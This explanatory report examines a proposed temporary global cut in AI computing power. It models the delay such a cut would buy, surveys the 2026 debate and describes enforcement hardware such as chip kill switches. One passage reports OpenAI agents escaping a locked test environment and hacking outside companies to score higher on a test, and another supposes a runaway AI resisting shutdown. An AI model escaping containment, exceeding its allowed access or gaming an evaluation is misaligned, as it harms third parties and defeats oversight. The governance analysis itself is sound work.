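# Cutting the world's AI computing power for a time: how much delay it would buy and how the delay should be spent

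## What is a temporary global compute reduction, and why is it proposed?

A temporary global compute reduction is a deliberate, time-limited cut in the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. "Compute" means the computing work that AI chips do. Supporters want to slow AI development at a dangerous moment, to give researchers and governments more time to make the technology safe or prepare for it.

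In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* that the world build the capability to cut its available compute by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a "critical period". That period would begin when AI close to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) showed signs of doing things that could end in catastrophe. The cut would apply to industrial-scale hardware in data centres, not to home computers. Buterin called this a soft pause, though it would leave only about 1 to 10 per cent of the world's AI computing running.

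Buterin proposed the compute cut as a fallback. A year earlier, he had begun promoting "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power rather than those that do harm or concentrate it. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. They argued that this was too soon to rely on good technologies alone, and that somebody would also have to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin thought this was the most compelling objection to his earlier essay. His answer starts with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. He would choose the compute cut if persuaded that the world needed something more "muscular".

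Two complaints about ordinary AI regulation shaped the design. Rules written around current technology go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill, the main American proposal of 2024, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and by the end of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He argued that cutting hardware avoids both problems. AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, so a limit on compute should stay relevant for longer. For the military problem, he sketched a chip component that halts the chip unless international bodies sign a permit every week. Such a control would stop all the machines or none, so a government would struggle to exempt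 its military's chips.

Buterin also argued that a switch of this kind would burden developers little until somebody used it, and that a target below 100 per cent would avoid the need to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries. He wanted the limit to bind every country equally, whereas export controls, by which a government denies chips to its rivals, require trusting one side. He thought it risky to follow Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

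Buterin wrote that the value of one or two years of delay "should not be overstated", but he presumably meant "understated", because he then claimed that a year of "wartime mode" can easily equal a hundred years of complacent work. He gave no calculation for the figure of a hundred, and it concerns effort more than time. A year of delay is worth many ordinary years only if governments and companies start to work as they would in a war, and a fall in compute does not make them do that.

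Buterin also suggested using the cut to help stop a runaway superintelligent AI. With ten to a hundred times less compute, the AI might lose a fast-moving fight against the humans trying to stop it. Because the AI would already be running, the cut would have to take effect quickly. As a way to gain time, he acknowledged, the cut is only a stopgap. A laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, so "we need something more stable to buy time for". His candidates were defensive technologies against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation.

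### What AI chips do

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and use them for three kinds of work. The first is training, in which software adjusts the billions of internal numbers that make up a model until the model performs well. The second is experiments, in which researchers train small models and test ideas to learn what deserves a large, expensive training run. The third is inference, in which the finished model answers users' questions or carries out tasks for them.

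Many of the same chips can do all three, so an owner can move them from one job to another. The jobs now overlap as well, because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. A chip running a finished model may be helping to build the next one. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, therefore uses different categories for regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It separates inference for outside customers, safety research, and capabilities R&D, which is the research, experiments and training that make AI more capable. Safety research can also need a great deal of compute, for experiments or for monitoring models while they run.

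More compute makes better models. Developers have found that a model's errors fall in a regular way as they train it with more computing and more data, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Chips are only part of the story, though. Better algorithms, data and training methods let developers reach the same capability with less hardware, as DeepSeek did. This is software progress. Researchers often combine the two in one quantity:

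effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company with a tenth of its old chips can do as much as it could before. But software progress also requires compute, because researchers test new methods by running experiments. A cut in chips would therefore also slow efficiency gains, though researchers disagree about how much.

Governments target hardware because they can find it and switch it off. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips, and large numbers of them need special buildings, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can also count them. Algorithms and finished models are harder to control, because a researcher can email an algorithm or remember it when changing jobs, and a thief can copy a model's file. Chips can still be hidden, however, and restricting them doesn't stop people from developing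 new ideas.

### Training caps, data-centre bans and "pacing"

Several other proposals would also slow AI by restricting what companies do with computing, and they differ from Buterin's in what they leave running.

A cap on training restricts one use of AI chips and allows the rest. The AI Futures Project's strictest version would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would stop frontier training but let companies keep earning money from every chip. The group sees two main weaknesses in this version, which are that companies could stockpile training data beforehand and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A milder version would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results the company must publish, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities R&D.

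That milder rule can come close to a soft pause. If a company had been spending half its compute on capabilities R&D, its allocation for that work would fall tenfold, the lower end of Buterin's range, with no chips switched off. However, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute spent on them would, which makes the effective fall only fivefold. The rule is far less disruptive than cutting all compute because users keep their services, but it requires more intrusive checking. Auditors need wide access inside the company to establish what each chip is doing, whereas under Buterin's scheme they need to know only whether it is on.

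A ban on new data centres limits the growth of compute but doesn't reduce the existing stock. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres, and Buterin replied on X. According to Anushka Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, Buterin argued that policymakers and engineers should work on a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent if the risks became more acute, rather than slow AI development now. He also wanted the debate to distinguish huge data centres from small or decentralised systems. Basu gives two versions of that point, one that limits on large sites could harm small ones, and another that such limits could slow AI more safely without holding small projects back. Only the second fits Buterin's January 2025 essay, which proposes sparing small hardware.

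Sanders went ahead in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would halt new data centres in the United States until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment, according to Matthew Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Sanders and Buterin disagree partly about timing, since a moratorium starts at once and a pause button is kept for an emergency. They also disagree about the size of the reduction, since a moratorium would not reduce the compute AI companies already have, and companies abroad could go on building.

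"Pacing" is the loosest of these terms. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or in all of them. A government could pursue that aim by cutting compute, setting a limit on risk, or allowing companies to use only older models in their AI research.

### The debate by late 2026

Pacing is the version of the idea that went mainstream in 2026, partly because of an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry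 might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Soon after publication, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), and Simon Willison later reported 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

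The request, like Buterin's, is to build the means now and decide later whether to use them. It is much less specific, with no mechanism, size or duration, which probably helped it attract so many names. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally in which only about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm had signed, ranging from 9.8 per cent at Anthropic to 1.9 per cent at Google.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic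 governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Critics doubted that he was the right person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

The pacing Amodei proposes is far from a soft pause. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The measures he announced last weeks. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Michael Parekh (2026) lists a 14-day wait before a new Anthropic model may help improve the next one and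 a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next large training run. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next.

The US government has shown no willingness to do even that much. President Trump has resisted slowing AI for fear that China would gain an advantage, as Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). At the end of September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Alessandro Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

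Most Americans, by contrast, think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, taken on 24–28 September 2026, 64 per cent said so, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Caroline Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a margin of error of 2.9 points and majorities in both parties, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The result looks solid, since the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February. But people who dislike the pace of AI would not necessarily support a measure that took away nine-tenths of its computing power, along with many of the services that people now use.

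### The argument in five premises

The case for buying time with a compute cut rests on five premises:

1. The work that would make advanced AI safe takes time, and at the present pace dangerous systems will arrive before people finish it.
2. Compute sets the pace of AI progress.
3. A cut that governments can actually impose would slow that pace.
4. People would use the slower period well.
5. What they produced would go on working after the cut had ended or lost its effect.

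Each of these can fail on its own, so each needs to be tested separately. Each can also fail only in part. If software progress makes up for half the missing chips, or if a tenth of the world's chips escape the cut, the argument still holds, but the benefit is smaller and may no longer justify the cut.

*Pacing the Frontier* evidently accepts that safety work needs time, since it asks for an option to gain more. But a cut in all compute also slows safety research, because safety researchers lose chips too. Suppose that AI takes three times as long to get from its current level to a dangerous one (a slowdown factor of 3), while safety research runs at half speed. Researchers then complete 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as much safety work before AI reaches the dangerous level as they would have without the cut. If safety research instead runs at a third of its old speed, they gain nothing. A cut helps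 only to the extent that it slows capabilities more than safety research, which is a reason to reserve some of the remaining chips for safety research.

How well people would use the time depends partly on when they get it. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. His argument supports Buterin's preference for holding the cut in reserve, but his company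 sells the models, and he wants to gain the time without a pause.

The last premise is the most demanding. If Buterin is roughly right that laptops trail supercomputers by five years, a two-year cut cannot permanently confine dangerous AI to a few large data centers. Whatever people build in those two years has to withstand dangerous AI that anyone can run at home.

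## How much time would a tenfold cut buy?

A two-year cut that left AI companies with a tenth of their research compute would delay AI progress by about 20 months, according to the most direct estimate available. The estimate comes from a model published in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. The model's median estimate is that AI takes about six times as long to get from one capability level to another when compute falls tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

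Those figures are for a cut during an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that could follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI. If governments cut compute two years before AI can do all of a company's coding, the median drops to about 5. The model is adapted from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI development, which relies partly on polls of AI researchers. The inputs are informed guesses, because nobody has taken away nine-tenths of an AI industry's chips before.

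"Research compute" here means the chips used to run experiments, to run AI agents doing research, and to train new frontier models. In the model, all three uses are cut by the same proportion.

### Why progress falls tenfold and then partly recovers

A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips still has its best model. It can keep training that model and use it to write code and plan experiments, but it can't do new computing at the old rate.

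The simple formula for effective compute, physical compute times software efficiency, works badly for a sudden cut. Forecasters usually count as physical compute all the computing a developer has ever used for training. Dividing that total by ten overstates the slowdown, because it treats the developer as if it had to train its best model again with less compute. Leaving the total alone and continuing to multiply it by rising software efficiency treats new algorithms as if they improved training runs that finished years ago, so the cut appears to slow progress by only about half, or less.

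The LessWrong model avoids both errors by applying software efficiency only to new training:

yearly gain in effective compute = training compute per year × software efficiency

A model's capability depends on the running total of these gains. If T is training compute per year, S is software efficiency and E is the total so far, capability grows at the rate T × S / E. When T falls tenfold, so does this rate. But software keeps improving while E barely grows, so the rate climbs again until capability is growing as fast as software. The recovery is only partial, because software itself improves more slowly when researchers can run fewer experiments.

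Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and its software improves tenfold a year, so its AI does too. Right after the cut, its AI improves at 10 per cent of the old rate. If software progress continues at 40 per cent of its old rate, the AI improves at about 18 per cent of its old rate after one year and 27 per cent after two. Over the two years, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in a little over four months at the old rate.

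The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. But companies sometimes have to start again, for instance to use a new architecture, and restarting would take far longer on a tenth of the chips. So a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model indicates.

### The slowdown factor

Three quantities determine the slowdown factor, N:

- k is the factor by which compute falls, so k = 10 for a 90 per cent cut.
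- m is the factor by which research effort falls as a result. It is also the immediate slowdown in software progress.
- b measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Software grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^b, so a larger b means that each improvement makes the next one more difficult.

The formula follows from comparing two companies with equally capable AI, one with all its chips and the other with a tenth of them.

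1. Once the pace has settled, capability and software grow at the same rate in each company. N is therefore also the ratio between their rates of software progress.
2. The company with fewer chips must have better software, or it could not have reached the same capability. Its growth rate T × S / E is N times lower, its T is k times lower and its E is the same, so its S must be k/N times higher.
3. Having already found those improvements, it faces harder problems, which slow its software progress by a factor of (k/N)^b. It also has m times less research effort. Together these give N = m × (k/N)^b.

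Solving for N gives:

N = (m × k^b)^(1/(1+b))

If ideas don't get harder to find (b = 0), the company can replace lost hardware with better software indefinitely, and N equals m. If they get harder to find very quickly, software can't make up for the missing chips, and N approaches k, the full tenfold slowdown.

With k = 10, m = 2.5 and b = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. The 2.5 for m comes from interviews and surveys behind the AI Futures Project's simulation, which suggest that ten times as much compute for experiments currently multiplies research effort by about 2.5. During an intelligence explosion, AI labour would be plentiful and experiments scarce, so losing experiments would slow research more than it would today. Raising m to 3.6 gives the median slowdown of 6.

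In a separate rough calculation for a company where AI has fully automated research, a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of about 3.3. The same assumptions imply a factor of 5.6 for a tenfold cut. Using 5.6 as m, again with b = 1, gives an N of about 7.5, which is inside the model's interval. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because these calculations rely partly on surveys by the same circle of forecasters.

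Most of the uncertainty in N comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The next largest source is how research effort responds to experiment compute, which the model bases on researchers' opinions.

### What a two-year cut would gain

At N = 6, AI makes four months of ordinary progress during a 24-month cut, so the cut buys 20 months. At 3.5 it makes about seven months of progress and the cut buys 17. At 8 it makes three months of progress and the cut buys 21. In general:

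time bought = length of cut × (1 − 1/N)

A temporary cut cannot delay AI progress by more than its own length, apart from any time needed to rebuild afterwards. Even stopping progress completely for two years would cause only 24 months of delay, four more than the median estimate. A one-year cut with a slowdown factor of N = 6 would cause ten months. The length of the cut therefore matters much more than the exact slowdown factor.

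Progress would be six times slower only while the cut lasted. Suppose dangerous AI is one year away at the ordinary pace. A cut could stretch that year to six, but only if it lasted six years. A two-year cut would allow four months of ordinary progress, leaving eight months to go once developers had their chips back. If governments had only switched the chips off, recovery could be quick, and an overhang of unused chips and ideas could even cause a sudden jump in progress. If governments had destroyed the chips, manufacturers would have to replace them first.

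Buterin's proposal would also cut research compute less than tenfold if companies could choose how to use the chips they kept. His 90 per cent cut applies to all industrial-scale AI computing, including the chips that serve customers. A company that had devoted half its compute to research could stop serving customers and use all its remaining chips for research, so its research compute would fall only fivefold. If N changes with the size of the cut as the formula implies, the slowdown factor would drop from 6 to about 3.5, and a two-year cut would buy 17 months of delay. Governments could prevent this by limiting research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 per cent cap on research, which they estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

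### Comparing the cut with growing compute

The LessWrong model compares a cut with a world in which compute stops growing on the day of the cut, but without a cut, compute would almost certainly keep growing. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, compute for experiments currently grows about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a company that escaped the cut would have nine times as much compute as when the cut began, and about 90 times as much as a company still held to a tenth of its original compute.

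This makes the delay longer than an estimate based on N alone. AI would still make the same four months' worth of progress in two years, but with growing compute it would have made that progress in less than four months. The delay is therefore between 20 and 24 months. It could be longer if chip factories and data-centre builders had also stopped work, because the world would have missed two years of construction. The delay beyond 20 months will shrink if compute growth slows anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects compute growth to slow because larger data-centre projects take longer to plan and investors prefer to expand in stages.

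Freezing compute growth early can cause a long delay, even without a cut. In one run of the AI Futures Project's simulation with no freeze, AI could do all of a company's coding in 2030, and superintelligence followed 16 months later. When the modeller stopped compute growth at the start of 2027, automated coding arrived in 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed automated coding by only about a year, to March 2031, but superintelligence then took another four years. A later freeze causes less delay because developers already have most of the chips they need for the next step.

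Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the same question using evidence on what models can do. They measured AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. The evaluation group METR devised this measure and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years.

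Their theory links the two trends. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, and software improves according to almost the same law as in the LessWrong model:

rate of change of S ∝ S^(1−b) × X^λ

Here X is the compute used for experiments and λ measures how strongly software progress responds to it. If X grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows λ/b times as fast as X. The growth rates of hardware and software are then both proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

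The equation leaves out researchers, both human and AI. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff and let their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so leaving out human researchers changes the result little. AI researchers could make a very large difference, because their numbers can grow much faster.

To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same amount. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation within each group of results, and 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data. At that slope, ten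 times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The fit is good, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive. The test also covers only the link between training compute and capability. It does not test the more important assumption for a compute cut, that a shortage of experiments would slow software progress.

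The projected delays are still large. The projections use OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that succeed half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that succeed 80 per cent of the time on such tasks would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend implied. If the levelling off among large models is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven. All these delays come from slower growth in compute, without any cut. However, the dates depend on data from before 2026, and the theory assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion.

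### Does compute still limit progress once AI does the research?

An intelligence explosion could reduce the value of a cut if millions of AI researchers could improve software without many more experiments. Sceptics reply that researchers must run experiments to learn what works, that experiments need chips, and that the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the dispute with a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Applied to AI research, the formula is:

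speed of software progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, compute is a bottleneck, and no amount of extra labour can raise the speed above a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is zero, there is no ceiling.

The second column below gives that ceiling. The last three columns apply the same formula to a world with 1,000 times today's research labour, before and after a tenfold cut in the compute available for experiments. Speeds are multiples of today's.

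| ρ | Ceiling with today's compute | Speed before the cut | Speed after the cut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17.6 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0 | none | 31.6 | 10 | 3.2 |

A tenfold cut in compute slows software progress most when a slowdown is least needed. If compute is a severe bottleneck, the cut slows progress almost tenfold, but AI researchers would not have sped it up very much anyway. If labour can easily replace compute, the cut slows progress only about threefold, and software still advances at ten times today's speed.

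The table assumes that the AI researchers keep their own chips. In a general cut they would lose most of those chips too, and the formula would then give a tenfold slowdown in every row. That is probably an overestimate, because ten times as many researchers and experiments are rarely ten times as useful.

Researchers disagree about which row is right. Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, enough to stop a software explosion early. Forethought replies that such estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best one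 would speed up progress sixfold.

The more specific disagreement is about experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these still need a lot of computing power. Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a decade. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near that size, yet software progress did not slow.

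Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Even on that view, compute would probably limit the later stages.

A later Forethought piece, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, weakens the argument from past progress. It reviews evidence that many of the best ideas in AI gain most of their value at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor in small experiments and an estimated 91 times as efficient at the scale where its inventors introduced it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that the notes discuss, training became about 21,400 times as efficient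 between 2017 and 2025 while compute was growing. At a fixed, fairly small amount of compute, it would have become 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven.

Software progress may therefore have stayed fast because growing compute kept making existing ideas more valuable, and a cut would remove that benefit. The evidence is strongest for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages account for much recent progress, but researchers have no comparable measurements for them. Forethought adds that software progress could also continue despite a cut, because today's larger scale may have made new ideas useful that nobody has yet exploited.

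Direct measurement has not settled the question either. Whitfill and Wu (2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided spending between researchers and compute as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when firms can readily replace one input with the other and zero when they can't at all. Their estimate was 2.58 using total research compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted near-frontier experiments instead.

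Whitfill and Wu's two results support opposite sides, and their data are too weak to show which is right. They had only 27 observations and, for lack of better information, assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption could badly distort the result for near-frontier experiments.

Compute may not be the only limit on the speed of AI research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers will duplicate one another's work unless somebody coordinates them. If these limits are significant, an intelligence explosion would be slower than many models predict. But a cut in compute would also buy less delay, because a company that can't use all its chips productively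 would lose little if it had fewer.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used new data from OpenAI to calculate that since about February 2026 the errors its models make in predicting unseen code have fallen seven times faster than they did from 2022 to 2025. If AI researchers caused this with little extra compute, ideas are easier to find than the LessWrong model assumes, and the slowdown factor should be lower. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. That explanation would be consistent with compute still mattering a great deal.

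The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but is only a few months ahead in AI research. A worldwide tenfold cut could still slow research by a large factor, because Chinese companies can now learn from American models and published research, whereas in a worldwide cut nobody would be further ahead to learn from.

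Researchers have not ruled out either answer. METR (2026) summarised a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven economists. It judged that the evidence for limits from data, compute or experiments was not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remained possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, leaves the effect of experiment compute to future research. A slowdown factor of 6 is a reasonable central guess, but the lower end of the interval is more likely if AI labour can easily replace experiments.

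### A 99 per cent cut

Buterin's range extends to a hundredfold cut. If the second tenfold reduction has the same proportional effect as the first, the slowdown factor is squared. The median rises from 6 to 36, and the interval becomes roughly 12 to 64. At N = 36, AI would make about three weeks of ordinary progress during a two-year cut, so the cut would buy a little over 23 months. Across the interval, it would buy between 22 and almost 24 months.

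Cutting compute by 99 per cent instead of 90 therefore adds about three months of delay in the median case, while leaving a tenth as much compute for everything else. The deeper cut helps more if the tenfold cut would have worked badly, and at the low end of the estimates it raises the delay from 17 months to 22.

None of the models is reliable this far outside experience. The formula assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way across the whole range, and the builder of the LessWrong model doubted that this holds today even for a tenfold cut. With a hundredth of the compute, researchers might be unable to test ideas that only work at large scale, and progress would be slower than the formula predicts. They might also turn to theory and very small experiments and do better than expected. For a two-year cut, these errors hardly change the delay, since slowing progress by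 any factor above 12 delays it by at least 22 months.

Chips hidden from the cut could greatly weaken it. A 99 per cent cut leaves so little computing power in the open that even a modest hidden stock would exceed it. If secret projects kept 9 per cent of the world's AI compute running, a tenth would remain in total, and the intended hundredfold cut would be only tenfold.

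## How could a cut be imposed and checked?

Governments could cut compute by having an off switch built into AI chips. They could also find and register the chips, then send inspectors to make sure the owners turn them off. Buterin prefers the switch, but engineers are still developing the tamper-proof hardware it needs, and that hardware would then take years to spread through the world's data centres. A cut in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on registers and inspectors.

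### The weekly-signature chip

The switch that Buterin describes in *d/acc* uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The switch would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a small trusted component in all industrial AI hardware. The component can recognise the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
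2. Every week, the three bodies sign a permit for AI hardware to run.
3. The owner of each machine goes online, fetches the permit and passes it to the component, which checks all three signatures.
4. If a signature is missing, the hardware stops when the previous permit runs out.

The permit doesn't name any machine, so it works on every chip. If the three bodies signed a permit just for one country's army, anyone who got a copy could run their own machines with it. As a further safeguard against secret permits, Buterin suggests that the component could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. An army could then use a permit only if everyone else could too.

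Because all three signatures are necessary, any one body could start a cut by refusing to sign, and the machines would restart only when all three agreed. Buterin doesn't say which bodies would sign. Governments would probably fight over the choice, since a state with enough influence over one body could halt the world's AI for reasons unrelated to safety. If two signatures were enough, no single body could force a halt, but two could keep the machines running when the third saw a danger.

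The design also rules out exceptions for hospitals and safety researchers, who would lose the use of their industrial chips along with everyone else. The 1 to 10 per cent of computing that Buterin would leave running consists of home computers and other hardware outside the scheme, so nobody could set it aside for safety work. The three bodies could make a partial cut by signing for only one week in ten, but everyone would then have to use their industrial chips in the same week.

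### How long the hardware would take

Buterin's component would go into new hardware, so chips sold without it would keep running. If the world's AI compute tripled every year, as compute for experiments does in the AI Futures Project's simulation, and every new chip had the component, chips without it would provide a tenth of the total after about two years. A refusal to sign would then cut compute by 90 per cent, to about what the whole world had when the scheme began.

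The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore covers old chips as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

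Engineers could add a component to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect that developing one that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, although less secure versions might be ready in months. Installing it could take another one to two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

Offline licensing is the closest alternative to Buterin's switch that could be ready sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", reviews it along with other controls. Each chip would be allowed a fixed number of calculations, then stop until a regulator issued a new licence. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips within about a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Intel already sells server processors with features that it can activate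 later in this way.

But firmware offers little protection against tampering. A regulator could also renew one chip's licence and refuse another's, so an army could get the exemption that Buterin's permit would deny it. A more secure design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that supervises it. Al Ramiah and colleagues say this needs several years of research.

American law is moving towards tracking chips, but not towards switching them off. In December 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting smuggling within a year of the act becoming law. Either regular inspections or a signal that reveals a chip's location would meet the requirement.

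To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

The American chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the act, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including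 a group of bills restricting chip sales to China in the same defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

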